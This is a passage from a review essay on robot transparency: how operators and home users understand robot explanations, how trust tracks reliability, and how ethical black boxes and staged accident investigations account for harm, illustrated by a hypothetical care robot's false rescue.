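Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may not need all three levels, and that the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. That combination would have been risky in the false rescue, because "About to turn the resident on her side" sounds sensible if someone has fallen, and only level 2 includes the belief the operator could have disputed.

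Uncertainty is hard to display well because people misjudge probabilities, especially extreme ones. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare numbers, and special training. They also advise military designers to present the chance of success rather than failure, because people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. A monitoring centre might have reason to do the opposite. If the detector's confidence were a true probability, "83% likely to have fallen" and "17% likely to be fine" would mean the same, but the second might prompt more operators to check the camera.

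Chen and colleagues want the model to make operators' trust match a robot's reliability rather than simply increase, so an operator who learns that a robot often makes mistakes should trust it less. A good display leads operators to accept the robot's correct decisions and override its wrong ones. Chen and colleagues expected one drawback, that operators would have more to read and process.

### Talking to remote robots

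An operator may see a distant robot only as a dot moving across a screen. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) describes MIRIAM, an assistant that operators can type or speak to as another way to find out what a robot is doing. MIRIAM connects them to drones, ground robots and underwater vehicles, for instance on offshore energy platforms. In an emergency there, one robot might inspect the area, another put out a fire and a third photograph the damage. Without MIRIAM, the operator would have to learn how each robot works.

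MIRIAM answers questions, passes on commands, and sends unprompted updates and alerts. It also tracks the situation and what each robot can do. If an operator wants to send a robot with a low battery to inspect an area, MIRIAM can explain why that robot cannot go and advise which one to use.

The evidence of benefit is modest. In a 2018 experiment, people rated how well they understood what the vehicles were doing and how they worked, before and after MIRIAM's explanations. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report that the explanations improved this understanding only marginally, and that the effect depended on how much the assistant told people and how it told them. Another 2018 study, led by their colleague Robb, found that the assistant's updates and alerts can help operators stay aware of what the robots are doing.

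The group was also trying out a talking robot head with facial expressions, partly to see whether it would increase trust. Under the army model, more trust is an improvement only when operators trust a robot too little.

Conversation also takes time. If the operator asked at 15:04:23 what the home robot was doing, the answer would probably arrive after the robot had taken hold of the woman. Conversation is better suited to questions the operator has after the event.

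### An experiment with 131 students

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested whether people make better decisions when they see a machine's reasons. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The students had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection, and allow for conditions shown on a map, such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle for each mission. It was right 75% of the time, and the students knew it could be wrong. They had 25 seconds to accept the suggestion or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

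In half of the missions, the display gave only the weight that the Recommender attached to each criterion. In the other half, it added the Recommender's calculations, the conditions it had considered and their predicted effect on each vehicle. The average results were:

| Measure | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
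| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Rejection of wrong advice was the only measure that did not clearly improve. The Recommender was wrong in 25 of every 100 missions, and the students followed its advice in about seven of those cases with either display. They did better with more information because they agreed more often with a Recommender that was usually right, failing to accept good advice in about seven of every 100 missions instead of ten or eleven.

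This is surprising because the fuller display let students catch the program's mistakes by comparing the map with the calculation. If the Recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but was missing from the calculation.

Sixty-seven of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. The confidence labels made no overall difference to the students' performance but did affect their decisions. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. A high confidence figure on an operator's screen could therefore make the operator less likely to catch a mistake like the false rescue.

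In 20 practice missions without advice, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds to choose. They were faster and about equally accurate when they received advice with little explanation, and their accuracy rose to about 87% with the fuller explanation. This comparison is rough because the practice came first, so the students may have improved with experience.

The task also differs from supervising a home robot because the vehicles waited for the student's choice, while the home robot had already begun to act when its operator received the alert. Students who get feedback after every mission may also behave differently from professionals who rarely see an error.

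### When explanations make operators too trusting

CERNA warned that operators may come to defer to a robot's decisions. Winfield and colleagues feared that explanations could cause overconfidence, which could make operators defer more.

The student experiment partly supports this concern. The Recommender was equally reliable with both displays, but Tatasciore and colleagues found that the students trusted it more and were more inclined to agree with it when the display gave more reasons. Some of that extra trust was justified, because the students had been rejecting too much good advice. But the extra trust did not help them when the Recommender was wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more information made people worse at telling good advice from bad. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque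 results*, found that transparency made people faster and more accurate, but also more dependent on automation.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a simulated control room. The operators responded faster to disturbances and reported less workload when the displays showed what automation was doing to individual components. But they noticed fewer deviations and checked the system less often when separate displays described the activities of a program running the whole plant. They may have watched the program's account of the plant instead of the plant itself.

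In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a program suggested route changes. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Those who could see the program's reasons were less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. Adding more information that was ambiguous reversed this benefit, and participants performed worse and were worse at judging when to trust the program. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Seeing the program's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and individual differences mattered more.

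One of the experiments in the 2022 review found that people with more information both accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which reports two experiments based on the army model, found that trust increased with transparency only up to a point, and that adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

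Explanations improve operators' decisions on average, but they don't reliably help operators catch the robot's mistakes. One reason may be that an explanation can sound sensible even when it rests on a false belief, as in the false rescue. To see the mistake, the operator needs evidence that does not depend on the fall detector, such as the camera image. Wright and colleagues offer some support for this, concluding that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. But the students who had both the map and the calculation still missed errors, so putting the evidence somewhere on the screen isn't enough. A display could show the picture beside the robot's belief and prompt the operator to check whether they match.

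### How much to show, and when

The prediction that explanations would increase workload has less support than the concern about trust. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues review, only two found more workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they had more text to read and rated their physical effort higher. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no difference or a reduction, perhaps because a good display spares operators from working things out. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had likewise found that people used a program's advice more accurately, without extra workload, when the program revealed more about its reasoning.

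These results may not apply in a busy monitoring centre. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and some had very few participants. An operator monitoring several robots could also receive several explanations at once.

Recent work suggests that a short explanation can be enough. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied 25 people who shared control of an assistive robot. The robot inferred the person's goal and helped them reach it. When it revealed the inferred goal, visually or through sound, people corrected it less often. Revealing its estimated probability for every possible goal did not consistently improve coordination or trust. CERNA might class people who need such a robot as users, but the participants did part of an operator's job by deciding when to correct it.

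*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared how people with different levels of expertise step in when they supervise a robot remotely. It concludes that operators need to be able to intervene on their own initiative and that robots should be able to request help. However, a robot may not recognise its own mistakes, so it may not request help when it needs it. Theodorou and colleagues identified this weakness in an older design, which alerted people only when the robot detected that its own behaviour was abnormal. The home robot detected nothing abnormal at 15:04.

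However, the robot made two close decisions, one on whether the woman had fallen and one on whether to assist her or call the operator. Designers could make it ask for help whenever a decision about touching a person is that close.

They could also send the explanation earlier. At 15:04:07.0 the robot concluded that the woman had fallen, but the operator's screen showed nothing until 15:04:23.1. If the screen had immediately shown "I think the resident has fallen" with the camera image, the operator would have had about 16 seconds to look at the image and stop the rescue.

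## What users learn from a robot's explanations

An explanation could be useful to the woman on the carpet even though she does not supervise the robot and will not repair it. It could help her predict whether the robot will take hold of her the next time she lies on the floor, and help her correct it by telling it to stop or asking someone to change a setting. It could also help her match her trust to the robot's reliability, which after the false rescue may mean trusting it less. Finally, it could make her feel at ease with the robot again.

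An explanation can benefit a user in one way but not in others. A friendly apology might calm her without helping her predict what the robot will do next. If she learned that the robot acts whenever its confidence reaches 0.80, she could predict its behaviour a little better but might feel more nervous. An experiment that finds one benefit is therefore weak evidence for the others.

### Watching a robot with and without its plan

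Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether untrained people understand a robot better when they can see its plan. Their robot, R5, is a small, cheap tracked vehicle that searches a space for people. Its plan has six main goals, which they call drives, ranked by priority. These include sleeping to save the battery, avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and, with the lowest priority, roaming.

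R5's behaviour is hard to understand just from watching it. The robot drives about, turns its sensor head, and sometimes stops or flashes coloured lights. It is hard to guess that the lights are meant to encourage a nearby person to move around in front of the robot, so that its heat sensor keeps responding and confirms that somebody is there.

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot online. For 23 of them, the video also showed the drives lighting up in ABOD3, the developers' display. The researchers hid the lower levels of the plan and did not explain the display. In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in a pen, usually for at least three minutes. A large monitor beside the pen showed the plan during some periods and was off during others.

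Both groups then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person with it was doing. One researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 without knowing which group it came from.

| Measure | Video only | Video and plan | In person, no plan | In person and plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
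| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Intelligence, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

People who saw the plan answered nearly twice as accurately in both experiments, and chance is unlikely to explain either result. The second result is slightly less reliable because visitors were grouped by when they came, and those without the plan were on average eight years older. Wortham and colleagues also report a maximum score of 6 for both experiments, although the second included a fourth question that they had dropped from the first because people misunderstood it.

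Even with the plan, people earned less than 60% of the points. Some participants with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was mapping the room, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. Part of the improvement may have come from reading the plan's labels. One drive was labelled "Detect Human", which is almost the answer to the question about the robot's task. Such labels are a good way to inform users, but a display with poor labels might have helped much less.

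The experiments also show why researchers should be careful with people's judgements of their own understanding. Of those who watched the video without the plan, 68% said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but their answers earned only 31% of the points. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the yes-or-no question was only about the robot's aim. The gap is still large enough to matter, because several later studies relied on ratings alone.

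### "Is the robot thinking?"

In the video experiment, 15 of the 23 people who saw the plan said the robot was thinking, compared with 8 of the 22 who did not. Those who saw the plan did not rate the robot as more intelligent. Wortham and colleagues had expected seeing the plan to make people describe the robot in less human terms, not more.

Wortham and colleagues suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, so the number of steps on the display surprises them. Alternatively, some people may use "thinking" to mean that a machine is processing information. If so, those who saw the plan and answered yes had learned something true.

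The result may also be a fluke. It had borderline statistical significance, and in person the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, it could matter at home, because a user who believes that a robot thinks may expect it to work out, as a person would, that someone reaching under a sofa has lost something.

### A robot that mutters and a plan on a phone

A visual display doesn't help people who cannot see the monitor. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) tested a robot that described its choice of behaviour aloud as it ran. In initial experiments, people understood the robot significantly better when it spoke. The improvement was about as large as with the visual display. Speech had no significant effect on their emotional response, although it may have made them feel slightly more positive about the robot.

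Speech also made people who watched a robot on video much more confident that they understood it, according to *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis. Their confidence could easily exceed their understanding, because average accuracy was no higher than 59% in any of the thesis's experiments. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

People also rated the robot as more intelligent and more likeable when it wore a simple cover that made it look like a bee, although it behaved almost identically. They understood it better, perhaps because they watched it more closely, but the explanations helped less because the cover drew attention away from them. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to make home robots look appealing, so they should test explanations on the finished product rather than a bare prototype.

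In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2019), Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues moved the display to a phone app, ABOD3-AR. A person points the phone's camera at the robot and sees its main drives beside it on the screen. Tapping a drive opens the steps below it, so the same person can choose how much detail to see.

Forty-five people watched R5, 22 of them with the app. On scales from 1 to 5, those with the app rated the robot more alive (3.27 against 2.39), livelier (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). They were no more likely to say it was thinking. Seventeen of the 20 app users who answered the question said they would trust a robot like this at home, compared with 11 of 20 people without the app. Rotsidis and colleagues count this difference as significant, but Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious and suits such small groups, gives a probability of about 8% that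 a gap this large would arise by chance.

The paper is also inconsistent about which group had the app. It was the first group according to the description of the method, but the second according to the results. The figures above follow the results.

Rotsidis and colleagues conclude that the app gives people a significantly better understanding of the robot. They asked participants to describe what the robot was doing, but they quote a random handful of answers without scoring them, so the conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They also suggest that app users trusted the robot more because they could see that it had no equipment for recording them, but one of the quoted app users thought it was "occasionally taking pictures".

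People may have been right to trust R5 more, since it is slow and has no sharp edges. But the home robot can take hold of people. If a lively display makes it seem friendlier without helping its owner predict when it will take hold of someone, she may trust it too much.

### How much to say, and when

In *Levels of explanation*, Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024) had sixty students remotely guide a robot around a simulated clinic with three patients. The robot drove by itself until it met an obstacle, then told the student how to steer around it, so the students had to act on what the robot said.

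Each student tried three levels of explanation:

- **High:** eight separate instructions, such as "Turn left 90 degrees" and then "Move forward". Each came after the student had completed the one before.
- **Medium:** four instructions that combined a turn with a movement, again one at a time.
- **Low:** one sentence at the start, "Turn left, then turn right and then right again and finally turn left".

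Half the students had 70 seconds to get past each obstacle, and the other half had no limit. In both groups, students at the low level did worst on everything Kumar and colleagues measured. They took longer, hit the obstacle more often, made more wrong movements, asked the experimenter for more help and trusted the robot less. The medium level was almost as brief, so the main reason was probably timing, since people do better with an instruction when they need it than with a list to remember.

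The amount of detail mattered less. Without a time limit, the high level of detail led to fewer collisions, wrong movements and requests for help than the medium level, but it did not make students faster or more trusting. With a time limit, the two levels did not differ significantly on any measure, although Kumar and colleagues had expected people in a hurry to do best with the medium level. In interviews, 13 of the 30 students with a time limit preferred the high level and 12 the medium. Some said that detail calmed them under pressure, while others said it slowed them down.

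These results apply only loosely to the woman on the carpet. All the students had programmed robots before, and most of what Kumar and colleagues call explanations were steering instructions that told the students what to do but not why. The researchers left the reasons for later work. The trial therefore measured how well people could carry out a robot's plan, but not whether they would have noticed a bad one.

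*Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* also supports explaining a robot's behaviour as it happens. It describes a robot that handled clothes and sometimes made errors or behaved unexpectedly. The researchers recruited 85 people, some of whom did not pass the quality checks. Short explanations in real time scored highest for transparency, followed by detailed explanations at the moment the robot changed its plan.

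The home robot changed its plan at 15:04:17.5 and reached for the woman's shoulder about five seconds later. It could have used that time to say "I think you have fallen, so I'm going to turn you on your side." That would have given her a chance to object, provided the robot could hear her over the radio.

### Explanations that come with better behaviour

Most people in these experiments were much younger than the likely owner of a robot that watches for falls. Aharony, Krakovski and Edan (2023) worked with 21 residents of an independent living facility, aged 75 to 85, in *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer*. A robot called Gymmy demonstrated arm exercises, counted correct repetitions and gave feedback.

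Each resident trained with two versions of Gymmy. The basic version named the exercise and the number of repetitions, which it chose at random. The fuller version adjusted the number to the person's performance and preferences and explained each change, for instance by saying that the last exercise had gone well. Halfway through, it also asked whether the person wanted more or fewer repetitions.

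On seven-point scales, the fuller version scored higher for usefulness (5.77 against 5.03) and slightly higher for ease of use (6.20 against 6.02) and attitude (6.23 against 6.04). Enjoyment also rose. Trust (5.78 against 5.62) and people's intention to use the robot again did not change significantly.

The study cannot show that explanations caused these improvements, because the robot's behaviour changed too. A trainer that adapts to someone's strength is likely to seem more useful than one that picks numbers at random, even if it explains nothing. The success rate, the share of requested repetitions that people completed, rose from 65% to 73%. This difference could be due to chance, and a robot that asks for fewer repetitions after a poor result would tend to raise the rate without any explanations.

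Aharony and colleagues also excluded four people who had not noticed any difference between the versions, and two more because of technical problems. The added explanations had apparently made the least impression on those four residents, so the study provides little evidence about users like them. In an earlier pilot, 51 engineering students could not reliably tell three versions apart, so the main study used two. Designers may put a lot of effort into distinctions that users never notice.

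Even so, Gymmy's question halfway through gave people something that R5's display did not. They could change what the robot did next.

### Seeing a plan and being able to change it

In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of control more directly. SHRIMP is a program for people without robotics training to direct a pair of robot arms in tabletop tasks. The user types a request, such as clearing everything into a box, and a language model turns it into a plan that the user can watch in simulation before the real arms move.

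Thirty-five people each did one task, such as setting a table or preparing a snack, with three versions of the program. One version hid the plan, and another showed only its main steps. The full version also let people open each step, go through the plan bit by bit and edit it, for example by changing where an arm would put down a cup.

The full version scored higher than the hidden plan for transparency (4.77 against 4.34 out of 7) and for people's sense of control (3.50 against 3.15 out of 5). Just seeing the main steps did not significantly improve either rating. Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to both see a plan and interact with it.

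That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not quite establish it. The full version showed more of the plan and also let users edit it, so either change could have raised the ratings. The full version also did not score significantly higher than the one with only the main steps. A fourth version, with all the details but no editing, would have helped separate the two effects.

Control also took effort, as people rated the full version more demanding than the one with only the main steps. The difference was clearest in the easiest task, where they had the least need to edit. They completed no more of the task with the full version and did not find it more usable.

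Some participants commented that the visible plan helped them reword their requests, because comparing the two showed them that the program had understood them differently. Six reported that similar requests had produced different plans. One wrote, "I am still confused on why I was successful the first trial". The display listed the steps the language model had chosen, but did not explain why it had chosen different steps for similar requests.

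### Asking people what they need to know

In all these studies, researchers decided what to explain and then tested it. In *Co-designing Explainable Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues instead started with the people who would work with the robot, staff in the geriatric unit of a care centre. Together they settled on a patrol robot that alerts nurses by phone, much like the one in the rehabilitation unit.

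At first the robot was a prototype that engineers steered by remote control, four hours a day for seven days, across morning, afternoon and night shifts. The team then listed 37 situations in which nursing staff might not understand the robot. They rated each from 0 to 5 for how likely it was and how serious the confusion would be, and averaged the two ratings to decide what to work on first. They also noted what could help before, during and after each situation.

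In one entry, similar to the false rescue, the robot reports a fallen person when the patient is sitting in a chair. The nurse would want to know what the robot had detected and why it reported a fall. The proposed alarm shows the camera image with the relevant part marked, the reason for the alarm and a colour indicating the robot's confidence. Staff confirmed that the image helped them decide whether to act on the alarm or dismiss it. They also asked for the notification to include the location.

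Within the same building, managers wanted explanations after the event so that they could trace incidents, while nurses cared more about the robot working well. Gebellí and colleagues gathered no user data, so they report their experience with a design method but do not measure its benefits. The 37 entries cover only nursing staff, so patients, who are the users in CERNA's sense, would need entries of their own.

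A robot can also try to fit its explanations to one person. In a 2025 experiment with 110 people, Vinanzi studied a robot that estimates what a human observer believes, including false beliefs, and tested how this affects transparency and misunderstandings. Vinanzi reports that tracking people's beliefs benefited their collaboration with the robot. The woman with the sprained wrist might find such a robot easier to live with than one that relies on dialogue, because it could guess that she doesn't know it mistook her for a casualty and explain the mistake without questioning her first. It could also guess wrong and explain something she already knew.

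### Where the results agree and clash

The five main experiments measured different things:

| Study | Understanding | Acting with the robot | Trust | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wortham and colleagues | Scored answers | Not measured | Not measured | Emotions chosen from a list |
| Rotsidis and colleagues | Answers collected but not scored | Not measured | One question about having the robot at home | Ratings such as "friendly" |
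| Kumar and colleagues | Not measured | Collisions, wrong movements, time | Ratings | Ratings of how smoothly the interaction went |
| Aharony and colleagues | Ratings | Success in the exercises | Ratings | Ratings of comfort and enjoyment |
| Schroder and colleagues | Ratings | Success in the task | Not measured | Ratings of control and effort |

The studies agree most about timing. People benefit from information about what a robot is doing while it is doing it, whether they are watching it, steering it or listening to it talk. This helps designers, because a short running commentary needs only the latest decision events, not a long chain of causes.

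Seeing the robot's plan nearly doubled the accuracy of R5's observers, but SHRIMP's users did not rate the robot as significantly more transparent when they saw only the main steps. The results may differ partly because one study scored answers and the other collected ratings. The participants also began with different knowledge. SHRIMP's users had typed the request themselves and knew what the arms were supposed to do, while the science centre visitors who watched R5 had no idea what it was for. A simple view of the plan may help most when people do not know the robot's purpose. The owner of a home robot already knows that it tidies and watches for falls, so she may need more detail, such as what it counts as a fall.

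The results on trust are less consistent. Trust rose with the phone app and with well-timed instructions, but not significantly with Gymmy's explanations. The researchers asked different questions about robots that posed different risks, so these results need not contradict each other. More importantly, none of the experiments compared people's trust with the robot's actual reliability, so they can't show whether trust rose to the right level.

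None of the five tested prediction directly either. Researchers could have paused the video of R5 and asked viewers what the robot would do next, as they do when measuring operators' situation awareness. This gap is serious because participants in the household study by Wachowiak and colleagues gave their highest ratings to questions about how a robot would handle difficult situations, which a display that highlights the current goal does not answer.

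### Months of use at home

People are often curious about a robot when they first meet it. Of the 55 visitors who watched R5 in person, 46 said they felt curious, and Rotsidis and colleagues think seeing a real robot may explain why their participants were so interested. Curiosity probably makes people pay attention to explanations. After three months, they may ignore the display and find a muttering robot unbearable, even if it charmed them at first.

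Users' needs would also change. Kumar and colleagues expect people to want less detail once they know a task, and Aharony and colleagues call for a long-term study partly because people may need different explanations as they gain experience or become bored. Hearing the same reason every morning could lead a robot's owner to stop listening and miss an important explanation.

Rare mistakes are harder still to study. A false rescue might happen once a year, so a session of less than an hour is unlikely to include one unless the researchers stage it. An explanation is hardest to get right after such a mistake, when it has to help the woman decide whether to keep the robot, change its settings or stop lying on the carpet. People who watch a harmless robot in a pen do not face that decision, so researchers cannot tell what they would do from how friendly they rate the robot.

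First impressions of a robot can mislead, as the nurses found. They had thought that a robot could usefully deliver items to patients. After trying it, they found that most patients could not reach the robot to take anything, and that it was quicker to carry the items themselves. They also began to share all their ideas only after several days of working with the researchers. A questionnaire on the first afternoon would therefore have missed some of their ideas, as well as their change of mind about deliveries.

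A study in people's homes could combine owners' predictions of what the robot would do with the robot's trace. The trace could record when an owner asked for an explanation, which details she opened, and whether she then changed a setting or interrupted the robot. Every few weeks, researchers could describe a situation to her, such as her lying on the floor to look for an earring with the radio on, and ask what the robot would do. They could then check her prediction by running the same situation in a simulator.

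## Accounting for harm with a robot's records

The woman with the sprained wrist may want somebody to pay for her treatment, or the manufacturer to admit that the fall detector was wrong and fix it. "I thought you had fallen" explains why the robot acted, but not whether the designers set the threshold too low, whether the monitoring centre gave its operator too many robots to watch, or whether either of them owes her anything.

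Accounting for the harm relies on the same trace as explaining it, but the people who must answer for the harm may have reasons to dispute, shorten or lose that trace. Outsiders therefore need grounds to believe that nobody has altered it, and its owner has to keep it until someone asks for it, perhaps months after the injury. The trace also has to identify the software versions and human commands behind the robot's behaviour, or an investigator can't tell whose choices led to the harm. Somebody must also have a duty to answer, because even a perfect trace doesn't help the woman if the company that holds it is allowed to refuse to show it to her.

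### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that investigators would need the recorder to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establish who is responsible. They also argued that robots are unlikely to win public trust without it.

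*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applied the idea to robots with an "ethical governor", the part of the software that reasons about ethics. According to the paper, a record of the governor's states before an accident would let an investigator find out exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is too hopeful for a case like the false rescue, because the trace doesn't contain the designers' reasons for the scoring.

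*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a first draft of an open standard for black boxes in robots that interact with people, five years after the original proposal. The researchers call the box "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to put such a robot into use without one. They modelled it on the flight recorder, which larger aircraft began to carry in 1958 and can now store more than 1,000 measurements.

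The draft divides the contents of the box into three types of record, each with a date and time:

| Record | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|
| About the robot (one record) | Robot's name, manufacturer, name and contact details of a responsible person, name and version of the recorder | Robot's version and serial number, operator |
| About the stored data (one record) | Number of records, dates and times of the oldest and newest | Fields defined by the manufacturer |
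| About the robot's operation (many records) | Time on the robot's own clock, checksum | Motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, battery level, sound clips, camera images, commands to the robot and its replies, decisions and reasons, fields defined by the manufacturer |

The draft makes all data about the robot's behaviour optional to record, including its decisions. Read literally, it would let a manufacturer comply with a box that stored little more than the time.

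If a manufacturer uses the decision field, the box stores a four-digit code, followed by a reason if there is one. In the draft's example, the box records a wheeled robot's left turn as code 0020 with the reason "obstacle detected". The manufacturer or operator decides what each code means, so an outsider needs their list of codes to read the record. The draft has no field for rejected options, which Temel's TRACE framework saves, or for the versions of individual programs. The home robot's manufacturer could define extra fields to record that the robot rejected calling the operator and that it ran version 4.2 of the fall detector.

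The suggested recording rates are low. The box might store motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds or less often, and commands and replies as they occur. In the false rescue, about 16 seconds passed between the detector's mistake and the operator's alert. The box would have saved one or two images from that time, probably not including the one the detector misread. The woman could also have pulled away between two readings of the arm's position.

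When storage is full, the box overwrites its oldest operating records. The draft's example box contains 400 records, which would cover about eleven minutes at the suggested rates. A real box could hold far more, but the draft has no rule for locking the records of an accident. If nobody switched the home robot off after the injury, it could go back to tidying, and new records could gradually overwrite the evidence.

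Data must flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Yet Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use the box to answer "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot's control system would have to read the record. A separate program that reads a copy might avoid the conflict.

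In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) calls the draft incomplete because it specifies only the data and their format. The draft therefore does not specify who may read the record or who must preserve it.

### A staged accident with a care robot

Accident investigators have little experience with robots that work among people. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues call robot accidents inevitable in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Factory robots usually work inside safety cages, but a care robot works in the same kitchen as the person it helps. RoboTIPS, a project begun in 2019 by researchers in Bristol and Oxford, therefore staged accidents to test both the ethical black box and the investigation process.

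The first took place in April 2022 in a laboratory flat in Bristol. In the scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly resident, Ross, injured on the kitchen floor beside an overturned chair. Pepper, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body, is moving about aimlessly. It is supposed to call for help if Ross stops moving, but apparently has not. Volunteers played Ross, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. Only the man who played Ross knew the whole plot beforehand, so the others could testify about events that had surprised them.

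Two colleagues from Oxford, one from a robotics institute and one from a computer science department, investigated without knowing what had happened. They inspected the flat and the robot, read the data from the box and interviewed all five people. Winfield reports that they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident despite some unreliable testimony, and that they recommended changes to how people ran the service. Winfield withheld the detailed findings so that the team could reuse the plot.

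The team did so in July 2022 with two new investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety. According to RoboTIPS (2025), they too identified the robot's role correctly.

These successes are encouraging but hard to interpret. The researchers who wrote the plot also judged the answers, and no investigators tried to solve the same case without the box, so it is unclear how much the recording helped. Real investigators would also have no script to check their conclusion against.

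### The exoskeleton that lost power

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes the most detailed case. In February 2024, volunteers acted out a warehouse accident involving a powered frame that helps its wearer lift loads. Paul, who is wearing the frame, scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul pushed him with the frame's extra strength, and Paul denies it. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and goes back to lifting boxes without a supervisor. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious.

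The box recorded twelve values every second. Six concerned the wearer's muscles and the resulting decisions to drive the elbow motors, and the other six gave the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, a fault that was not part of the plot prevented the box from capturing the muscle readings.

Carl Macrae, the professor who led the investigation, and a second investigator arrived after the performance. They inspected the scene and the frame, interviewed the people involved and then examined the data. They soon realised they had two accidents to explain.

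For the scuffle, the data showed no movement of the frame's arms, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. Without the muscle readings, the investigators could not be confident, and they never established whether Mike had tripped. For the later accident, every value fell to zero at the time of Paul's fall. The investigators concluded that the frame had lost power while he was lifting, which was what the researchers had planned. (For safety, the team had actually cut the power when Paul was not moving a box.)

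Witnesses supplied most of what the box had not recorded, including the argument, the manager's advice and the supervisor's absence. Paul remembered that he could not raise his hands to protect his face because the frame had stopped responding. The paramedic found it too stiff to move and slow to remove. These details led the investigators to recommend that a power failure should never freeze the frame under load. They also recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and other workers, and a binding rule that work stops when a manager says so.

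Winfield and colleagues describe the zeros as clear evidence of the power loss, but later in the paper they point out that a fault in the box could equally produce zeros. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working. In the home robot, a heartbeat would help show that the recording had no gaps during the seconds when it contained no operator command.

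The investigators also wished they had read the data before the interviews, because they would have asked more specific questions. They had trouble interpreting the data without an expert on exoskeletons. An open file format helps outsiders open a record, but they may still need someone who knows the robot to explain the values.

Robots with reasoning software can produce detailed accounts of their own behaviour and that of people. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues consider what this means for accident investigations. Such accounts may in future serve as a kind of testimony. These accounts may be easier to read than a table of numbers, but the software may make mistakes, so an investigator should check them against the trace, as they would check a witness's account.

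### When the harm is psychological

In June 2023, RoboTIPS staged a mock investigation into a young girl's attachment to a robot dog. In the scenario, the attachment becomes addictive and then stressful, partly because a software virus changes the dog's behaviour. The researchers staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators used testimony and data from the recorder to determine why the dog had misbehaved. In February 2025, the team presented findings from its mock investigations at a conference on AI safety in Paris. It has argued for using data recorders to investigate psychological accidents as well as physical ones.

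Such accidents fit the flight-recorder model badly. If a wrist is sprained at 15:04, an investigator can look at the records from the seconds around it. But distress may build up over weeks, so a box that overwrites its oldest records could erase the beginning of the problem before anyone noticed it. The box could show how often the girl played with the dog and when its behaviour changed, but her parents or teachers would have to describe what the dog meant to her. An investigator would then have to judge whether the virus caused the stress or only worsened an attachment that the toy's design had encouraged.

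### What European law requires

In 2019, the founders of RoboTIPS wanted the law to require a black box in every robot, as UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* records. European law has not gone that far, but it does contain several duties to keep records:

| Law | What it covers | How long | Starts to apply |
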